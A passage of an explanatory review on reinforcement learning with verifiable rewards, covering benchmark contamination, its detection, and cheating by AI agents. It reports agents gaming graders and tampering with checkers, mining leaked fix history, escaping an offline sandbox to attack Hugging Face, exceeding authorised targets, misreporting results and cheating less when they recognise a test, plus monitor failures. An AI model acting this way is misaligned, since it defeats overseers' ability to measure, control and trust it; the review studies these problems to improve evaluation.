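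In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that random rewards can work without leaked questions. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic problems. One came from the end of pretraining, and another from slightly later, after training on 5 billion tokens of a new mixture that included task-focused data. They trained both versions on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the rollouts came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7.

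They also replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. An even later version of OLMo-2 started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training text contained no real questions, so it could not have prompted the model to recall their answers.

Mao and colleagues emphasize their best runs, so these figures need care. The 68.5% was the best of 32 runs. With rollouts from the earlier version, the later model gained 4.5 points on average, but 4.2 of those points came from a single run that reached 80%. The later version had also just been trained on task-focused data, so practice on similar problems may matter even when no test question has leaked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause unresolved. For Qwen on MATH500, memory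 and habit probably both contribute, and no published experiment has cleanly separated them.

### Detecting a leak after reinforcement learning

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on their deliberately contaminated models. They measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a leaked question a higher suspicion score than a clean one (50% for random guessing).

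Before RL, several detectors scored near 50% on the contaminated Qwen model, which is about the level of guessing. LiRA scored highest at 89.1%, and three simpler methods based on token probabilities averaged 73.4%. After a short GRPO run on clean questions, LiRA fell to 80.1% and the simpler methods to an average of 58.3%. After 156 updates, the simpler methods were close to guessing. LiRA still worked fairly well, but it needs data resembling the training set, which outsiders rarely have.

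The inflated score outlasted the evidence. After the same RL, the contaminated Qwen model still scored 5.0 points above the clean one, compared with 8.8 before. For Llama, the gap was 6.3 points, compared with 7.4. (Wang and colleagues give 7.1 points for Qwen, but they compare the contaminated model after RL with a clean model that had no RL.)

The researchers trace the loss of evidence to clipping. Before RL, the model is more confident in its correct answers to leaked questions than to unseen ones, and many detectors rely on that difference. Their analysis suggests that clipped updates raise confidence more on the unseen questions, which closes the gap. In an experiment without clipping, one detector's AUC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Clipping is a standard part of GRPO, so a developer who accidentally fine-tuned on test questions could erase the evidence without knowing it.

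Detection was also poor when the researchers contaminated models that could already reason well. The average score of one such model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all detectors performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, so there was little difference between seen and unseen questions to detect.

Tao and colleagues designed a detector, Self-Critique, for questions that leak during RL itself. It relies on the habit that RL leaves behind:

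1. The model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token. The detector records the entropy at each token, which is zero when the model is certain and higher when it is undecided.
2. The model sees its own answer and a request to solve the problem in a different way. The detector records the entropy again.
3. The detector compares the two sequences and multiplies their similarity by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer.

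If the model can't depart from its original path, the two sequences look alike and the question gets a high suspicion score.

Tao and colleagues planted half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 questions in RL training data, and ran similar tests with synthetic logic puzzles. The Self-Critique detector had an average AUC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing detector. Self-Critique is better than guessing, but at 0.70 it still ranks a clean question above a leaked one in three comparisons out of ten. The AIME results are also imprecise, because with 15 leaked and 15 clean questions, an AUC of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.09.

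The method has other limits. Tao and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters in the main experiments. Leaks during pretraining make later leaks harder to detect, and in a test on school mathematics the detector worked better on questions with weaker signs of an earlier leak. The method also needs token probabilities, although those of the three most likely tokens are nearly enough. It targets leaks during RL, which added little to scores in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Tao and colleagues did not test it on the harder case of leaks during fine-tuning followed by RL.

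A newer method tests for contamination by measuring how well a model answers without room to reason. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tried it on 700 questions from MATH's training split, which OLMo's developers had openly used for training. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 22.1% against a reference score of 17.0%, and the method detected contamination with 99% confidence. For OLMo-2, which had also trained on the questions, the confidence based on accuracy was only 88%.

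### What a leak-free score can show

Removing every leak would not settle what a high score means. A benchmark often has a training split for practice and a test split for evaluation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on each split, tested both on the test split, and calculated what they call the Oracle Performance Gap:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after normal training) ÷ score after training on the test

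If practising on the actual test questions gave a large advantage, the gap would be large. With GRPO, it almost disappeared. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training split | RL on test split | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
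| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on a tenth of the MATH training split was enough to reach 73.6%, so it hardly mattered which problems the model was trained on. The researchers conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer enough to measure generalization. They found similarly small gaps with Llama-3-8B and with medical and logic questions.

The "oracle" models were trained with RL on the test split, but this training doesn't show them the answers, and the MATH oracle still failed a quarter of the questions it was trained on. The small gap therefore doesn't rule out an advantage from memorizing the test.

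The paper contrasts these results with supervised fine-tuning, where the gap on MATH was 35%. That comparison is hard to interpret because fine-tuning damaged the model. Even when fine-tuned on the test itself, Qwen scored 64.2%, down from 68.8% before. The researchers also dismiss pretraining leaks because RL clearly improved on the starting model. But random rewards also improved Qwen on MATH500, so an improvement can't rule out a leak.

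Their main point holds despite these objections. If the two splits contain much the same kinds of problem, a good score on the clean split suggests that the model can solve more problems of those kinds, but it is weak evidence about harder or less familiar ones. In another experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical, yet those trained on easy problems did much worse on hard ones. The researchers recommend reporting results for each difficulty level separately.

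### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects, and a model solves a task if its code changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

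OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. If no model could pass the flawed tasks fairly, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

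Remembering a benchmark's tasks from training can help a model pass its tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that was missing from the task description and roughly when the software's developers had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

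These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores. GPT-5 also had access to the correct fix when it generated the questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check that the questions did not reveal too much.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

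The best score, 80.3%, is higher than a model could reach by passing only sound tasks. It amounts to 587 passes, but even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound. At least 56 passes must therefore come from broken tasks. About 30 of the tasks that the agents flagged had tests too lenient to catch an incomplete fix. Even if the model passed all of these, at least about 26 passes came from tasks with overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading instructions, which the model could have passed by guessing the missing requirement or remembering it.

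### What each remedy gives up

The simplest protection against contamination is to test models on new questions. Qwen could complete half-shown questions from older benchmarks, but not from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 LiveMathBench. This protection lasts only until the questions enter the next model's training data, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Each year's competition also has few problems, which makes scores noisy, and if the problems are harder than the previous year's, lower scores can be mistaken for a decline in ability.

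Private tests stay useful longer. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. But secrecy makes independent checking harder. OpenAI could find the flaws in SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks and tests. A private test may contain just as many mistakes, and outsiders would have to trust its owner to find them. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

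Generated problems cost almost nothing, and a fresh set can't have leaked into training data, but they cover only what a program can write and grade. Success at ten-step arithmetic is weak evidence that a model can repair a large software project. A developer could also train on unlimited output from the same generator, and a high score would then show skill only at that type of problem.

Developers can also remove test questions from their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) searched for word sequences shared with its benchmarks, focusing on data used late in pretraining because earlier studies had found that models memorize most strongly near the end. Looser matching catches paraphrases but can discard useful problems. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) checked 59 items that a similarity filter had removed from RL training sets and found that 52 were different problems. Adding a judge to review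 the flagged items raised precision to 98.1%. The judge also caught 98.2% of the real overlaps, not counting any that the search had missed. Outsiders can't verify any of this cleaning if the developer keeps the training data secret.

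## Reward hacking observed in training and testing

A model can inflate its score by cheating during training or testing. During training, it may find a flaw in the verifier, earn a reward for exploiting it and become more likely to exploit it again. During a test, a finished model may exploit the grader or look up the answer, even if no training task rewarded that behaviour. The inflated scores look alike but need different remedies. If only the test is flawed, evaluators can repair it and run the model again. But if training taught the model to exploit verifiers, that behaviour is in its weights and can reappear in any test or job with a similar weakness.

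### The jump at Poolside

Staff at Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found that a training run for its Laguna M.1 model had gained about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put Laguna M.1 first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the jump looked suspicious because it didn't appear on other benchmarks.

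Like SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro uses past bugs from real software projects. The task files restored each project to its state before the fix but still contained its later history, including the fix itself. The agent had been searching that history and using what it found. Staff removed the later history from the files, then worked with Scale AI, which created the benchmark, to correct the public version. Others had reported this leak the year before, and Poolside found similar ones in three related benchmarks.

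This was only the easiest shortcut. Further transcripts showed that agents also tried to find the original project on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Blocking GitHub helped, but it was awkward because the testing software needed the site to install components. Agents then searched web archives, another code host and package registries, sometimes without success. The problem wasn't limited to Poolside's models. In one run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched the web for a solution to its task. Evaluators couldn't cut off internet access for that task because it required downloading a video.

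Some cases were hard to classify. On a graphics task, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Software engineers often do this, and Adams and colleagues don't think it can be dismissed as cheating.

In early tests on the version of the model most prone to hacking, adding an instruction not to copy existing solutions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Language models acting as judges were good at flagging specific known exploits but could not be relied on to catch new ones.

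Adams and colleagues don't give a corrected score for the run that reached 64%. The closest figure is Poolside's reported score of 49.2% on SWE-bench Pro for the released Laguna M.1. The company used repaired task files, averaged four runs, and found no significant reward hacking when a judge model and people reviewed the results. The released model may differ in other ways from the version that reached 64%, so the 15-point difference doesn't measure how much the earlier score was inflated.

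The case also involves both training and testing. The leak was in the test, but it was presumably there before the weekend, so training must have changed how the model behaved. Adams and colleagues don't report whether the training tasks had a similar leak that rewarded searching the history. Training may instead have made the agent better at exploring files in general, which would also help in honest work.

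### NIST's search of its own transcripts

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published a review of cheating in its past agent evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the summary, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. They distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, which, unlike contamination of training data, can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

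CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used three language models as reviewers, as CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. Each reviewer received:

- the transcript and the original score
- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore
- the intended solution, where available

The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating:

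| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of transcripts in which it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Finding newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Bypassing the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They also combine results from models that behaved differently. The SWE-bench figures cover five models with 498 tasks each, but CAISI attributes all five cases of passing tests without a real fix to OpenAI's o4-mini. That model's own rate was therefore 1%, and removing those passes would lower its score by one percentage point.

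CVE-Bench had a higher rate because several of its 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. The models were supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability to produce an effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. Some overloaded the server instead, and the grader accepted the result.

Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked models for guessing the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle. Every model it checked did this, some in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests in at least one task, which had no effect because the grading software restores the original tests. The low rates of successful cheating are therefore partly due to good defences, and are a weaker measure of how often models try to cheat.

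Internet access can have a larger effect on other benchmarks. CAISI's *Background* cites a Scale AI experiment in which blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mainly recommends reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, stating the rules in the instructions and enforcing them. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow models to install software and access a list of approved sites. It also revised its CVE-Bench instructions, which hadn't required models to use the specified vulnerability, to add that requirement and warn that any other method will count as a failure.

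CAISI also recommends that benchmark developers specify what tools and internet access a model should have. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

### Rates from newer models

The models in CAISI's review date from 2025 or earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered a more serious problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete half the time. It normally counts cheating as failure. For Sol, the result depended almost entirely on that choice, as METR (2026) reported:

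| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

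METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, but published no percentage. It notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks whose rules limited what they could attack. It used a language model to search the transcripts for actions outside those limits. All five models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026).

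These are rates of attempted cheating, so they can't be compared directly with CAISI's table. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also says that staff manually review the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results and that, to AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming an intent to deceive, and thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

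The newest rates come from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these results:

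| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the top models mean little. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

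### Tasks with no honest solution

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in frontier systems, where controlled study is impractical. It can also be hard to tell from a transcript whether a model solved a task or exploited it.

ImpossibleBench, by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, changes existing coding benchmarks so that a model can pass the tests only by violating its instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A model that follows its instructions should score zero, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. According to CAISI, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

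Anthropic has used impossible tasks to test its own models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, includes rates with and without an instruction not to hack:

| Model | Task | No instruction | Instruction not to hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
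| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

An instruction not to cheat roughly halved Mythos Preview's hacking rate on coding, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on computer use when given the same instruction. Telling a model not to cheat also helped at Poolside but did not fully solve the problem.

These rates don't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, where it can usually succeed honestly. They are more relevant to work at the limit of a model's ability and to tasks that people have set up incorrectly. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

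### Training a small model with a known loophole

ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show how training produces the behaviour. A separate experiment showed this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems for 200 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem. They deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace the function that checked its answers. The instructions named the function but didn't mention that the model could replace it.

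Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 updates. After training, 79% of its answers passed only because of the exploit, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so the behaviour came from the reward rather than from confusion about the instructions.

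The researchers then compared countermeasures, with three training runs for each. Two of the countermeasures used a monitor that flagged suspicious rollouts. One subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged rollout, and the other excluded flagged rollouts from the update.

With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking near 0% and exclusion kept it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems without hacking than the model trained without a loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it, but the result shows that preventing hacking need not make a model worse at its task.

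Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers tested several imperfect ones:

- **A perfect monitor with 10% of its labels reversed.** With penalties, one of the three runs learned the exploit, and the average hacking rate was 15%.
- **A probe**, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it eliminated hacking. With exclusion, one run learned the exploit.
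- **A language-model judge.** Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, although it still caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalties still gave some protection, but with exclusion two of three runs learned the exploit. Honest performance suffered under both methods.

Less accurate monitors generally led to worse programming performance. When a monitor wrongly flags a legitimate solution, the penalty discourages the good steps in it. Excluding flagged rollouts from training avoids this, and at the same monitor accuracy it preserved performance slightly better, by 2.3%. But exclusion doesn't discourage hacking, and when the monitor excludes many rollouts, the hacks it misses have a large influence on the small batch that remains.

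One failed run shows how an apparently good monitor can leave hacking profitable. A correct answer in the right format earned 3.5 points and a wrong one 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, so a hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not. With a 90% detection rate, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

On a problem the model couldn't solve, hacking therefore still had a higher expected reward than an honest wrong answer. To reverse this, the penalty would have to exceed 3 divided by the detection rate, or about 3.3 points at 90% detection and 4.3 at 70%. A larger penalty also does more damage whenever the monitor flags an honest answer.

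The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, where they told the model during training that exploiting the loophole was acceptable, then removed that instruction. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the instruction and stop when it is gone. Results varied widely between runs, and the most protective wording reduced honest performance the most.

The experiment tested one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off, on one planted loophole, so the ranking of the countermeasures may not hold for a frontier model with many tools. Each method also had only three runs, so a single run that learned the exploit could change the average a great deal.

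### Why a small flaw matters more with more training

Even a rare verifier exploit is more likely to appear in a longer training run, because the run includes more rollouts. The Qwen experiment generated about 51,000 rollouts per run. If an exploit had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, it would appear at least once in about 5% of runs of that length. The chance would be more than 99% over R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts.

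Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned the reward more likely. If an exploit is the only success in a group of sampled responses, GRPO gives it the same large advantage it would give a legitimate solution that was the only success. The effect is strongest on hard problems, where few legitimate solutions also earn the reward.

In a simple model of this process, each update multiplies the odds of using an exploit by a constant. Suppose the exploit starts in one rollout out of 1,000 and its odds grow by 8% per update, a rate chosen to resemble the Qwen runs:

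| Updates | Share of rollouts using the exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1% |
| 60 | 9% |
| 90 | 50% |
| 120 | 91% |

A developer who checked a small sample after 30 updates might see no problem. Doubling the run from 60 updates to 120 turns a minor error into the model's usual behaviour. Real training is less regular, but a short pilot run can still miss a flaw that is rare at first and becomes common with more training.

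When the verifier is a neural network, training the model for longer can also make the verifier less accurate. The verifier learns to score text from examples. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that as reinforcement learning changes the model, its answers move further from those examples and the verifier has to extrapolate. In the Qwen experiment, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy over the runs that ended in hacking. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

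### Whether better environments and graders are enough

Many of these problems have obvious engineering fixes. Removing the project history closed Poolside's first leak, restoring the original tests made edits to them ineffective, and a perfect monitor almost eliminated hacking in the small model. OpenAI's recent results also suggest that developers can reduce the behaviour substantially. OpenAI reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. It attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in pretraining data and in grading during reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the grading changes contributed.

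The limits of this approach are clearest for agents with broad access to tools. Evaluators can repair a known leak, but an agent that can search the web may find the solution somewhere else, and removing web access would make many tasks unrealistic or impossible. Adams and colleagues therefore argue that a grader must consider how an agent reached its result as well as whether the tests pass. Such a grader costs more to run, and a model can learn to exploit it too.

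In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

It is also uncertain whether more capable models cheat more. ImpossibleBench found that they generally did. AISI found no clear trend and thinks training methods matter more than capability. In Gray Swan's results, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have the lowest cheating rates. These findings are compatible if capability makes exploits easier to find while training determines how often a model uses them. AISI warns that cheating could become more harmful even at a constant rate, since more capable models may find exploits that do more damage and are harder to detect.

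The most difficult dispute is over how to interpret a low cheating rate, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show.

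Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but in about 30% of runs on a benchmark that peralice is helping to develop. On that benchmark, peralice at first thought some of the cases flagged for Fable 5.2 were grader errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its code.

When METR evaluated Sol, it had warned that if later models cheated much less, they might have become more honest or merely better at avoiding detection, and that an outside evaluator without deep access to the developer's internal systems could not tell which. METR found Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour.

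## Proposals for cheaper training and more reliable evaluation

Researchers had described most of these problems before anyone trained a reasoning model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a way to use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no score of their own, such as running a business. People would judge an agent's behaviour, a neural network called a reward model would learn to predict their judgements, and the agent would train on those predictions. They expected five obstacles on harder tasks:

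- People might have to give more feedback than anyone could afford.
- The reward model might be wrong about situations unlike its training examples.
- The agent might find loopholes in the reward model (reward hacking).
- Some actions would be so harmful that the agent must never try them, even while learning.
- The agent might behave badly despite a correct reward, for example because rewards came too rarely to learn from.

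Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in what counts as success, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Models gamed the grader in CAISI's tests by overloading a server instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability. Known examples of tampering were still "somewhat contrived" in 2018, but Qwen3-4B has since tampered with its reward by replacing the function that checked its answers. The remedy for gaming is a more accurate reward, and for tampering it is more secure software.

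Five years later, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted the difficulties into tractable ones, which better methods could fix, and fundamental ones, which would need a different approach. They considered reward hacking fundamental, along with the trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback. In some studies they cite, people judging model outputs agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. In another study, people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, even with unlimited time.

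Automatic verifiers removed much of the feedback problem. A program graded all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's rollouts, and a fixed rule doesn't become less accurate with repeated use or as the model changes. But a test suite is an imperfect substitute for what the developer wants, so reward hacking persisted. Rewards also remained sparse, with one score for thousands of tokens. For work that no program can check, labs now use language models as graders, which brings back many of the errors of a trained reward model.

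Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a language model with it and asking people whether they like the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the same mistake can affect both. Verifiers have the same problem when a coding model trains on test suites and then takes a benchmark graded by test suites.

Leike and colleagues proposed training assistants to help people evaluate tasks that are too complex to judge alone. A person evaluating a novel, for instance, could have one assistant summarize the plot and another check the spelling. Labs partly test this idea when they use models to grade work against rubrics. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging work is usually easier than doing it, and they left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow as each generation helped to train the next.

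### Spending less on rollouts

Developers can skip some training runs entirely by predicting the results of large runs from small ones, as in ScaleRL. In the remaining runs, generating text usually takes most of the time, so speeding it up is the obvious way to save time.

A developer can use each rollout for several updates. If generation takes a share g of the time per update and each rollout serves k updates, the time saved is

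saving = g × (1 − 1/k)

| Share of time spent on generation | Each rollout used twice | Each rollout used four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 70% | 35% | 53% |
| 90% | 45% | 68% |

These are upper limits because they assume the model learns as much the fourth time it trains on a rollout as the first. This becomes less true as the model's weights move away from the weights that generated the rollout.

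Keeping GPUs busy can save more. Suppose a GPU works on eight rollouts at once, and seven finish after 39 seconds while the last takes 157. If nothing replaces the finished rollouts, the GPU uses an average of only 34% of its rollout slots over the 157 seconds. Starting new rollouts in the empty slots could nearly triple its output, provided that each rollout runs at the same speed. Systems that freeze unfinished rollouts or train asynchronously are designed to reduce this idle capacity.

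Stopping groups early when they look hopeless saves rollouts, but it can also reduce the number of useful groups per rollout. Suppose a rule generates four rollouts per problem and continues to 16 only if the four include both successes and failures. On problems that the model solves 5% of the time, the rule cuts the average from 16 rollouts to about 6, but it also discards two thirds of the groups that would have contained a success. The developer therefore gets about 15% fewer useful groups per rollout than without the rule.

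The rule works better when a training set mixes impossible problems with manageable ones. If the model always fails on half of the problems and solves each of the others 25% of the time, the rule gives about 36% more useful groups per rollout, because it spends only four rollouts on each impossible problem. A developer who trains on the same problems repeatedly could do better still by recording past success rates.

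Capping rollout length saves compute, but in the ScaleRL experiments the longer limit led to a higher performance ceiling. A developer planning a short training run may accept the lower ceiling.

The measured savings come from changes to the algorithm. Larger batches with a retuned learning rate cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29%. In Wei and colleagues' command-line experiment, a critic cut GPU-hours by about 59% at a similar score, after counting the critic's preliminary training. These results come from different models and tasks, so there is no reason to expect the savings to add up when the methods are combined.

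### Training specialists and sharing tools

A lab can train separate models for separate fields and merge them, as DeepSeek did with more than 40 teachers, instead of training one model on everything in a single long run. Each specialist can have its own length limit and number of updates. At Microsoft AI's median durations, a mathematics specialist could finish 13 rounds of rollouts in the time a software engineering specialist takes to finish one. If a verifier is faulty, the lab can repeat one specialist's training and the merge instead of the whole run. Training specialists separately saves time and limits the damage from mistakes, but it may not save compute, since the merged model still has to learn from all of them.

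Open models let researchers study the effects of training without paying for it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a replication from an AI safety course. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI developed the original test, which checks whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about pleasing its grader. They took copies of a model from different points in training and used invented documents to teach each one the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They then tracked which of the two the model tried to please.

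vigji repeated this with Olmo 3, whose developers had published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Olmo's training differs in many ways from a frontier lab's, so the result doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. It does show that the effect may not occur in every model trained with verifiable rewards. vigji also published the code, training documents and test outputs, so anyone who doubts the null result can check it.

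Sharing environments would similarly spread their cost, and more people would look for flaws in the verifiers. But once developers train on a public environment, it is no longer a reliable test of their models. Lambert calls for more funding for open post-training, which would help pay for the training runs, a cost that shared code doesn't remove.

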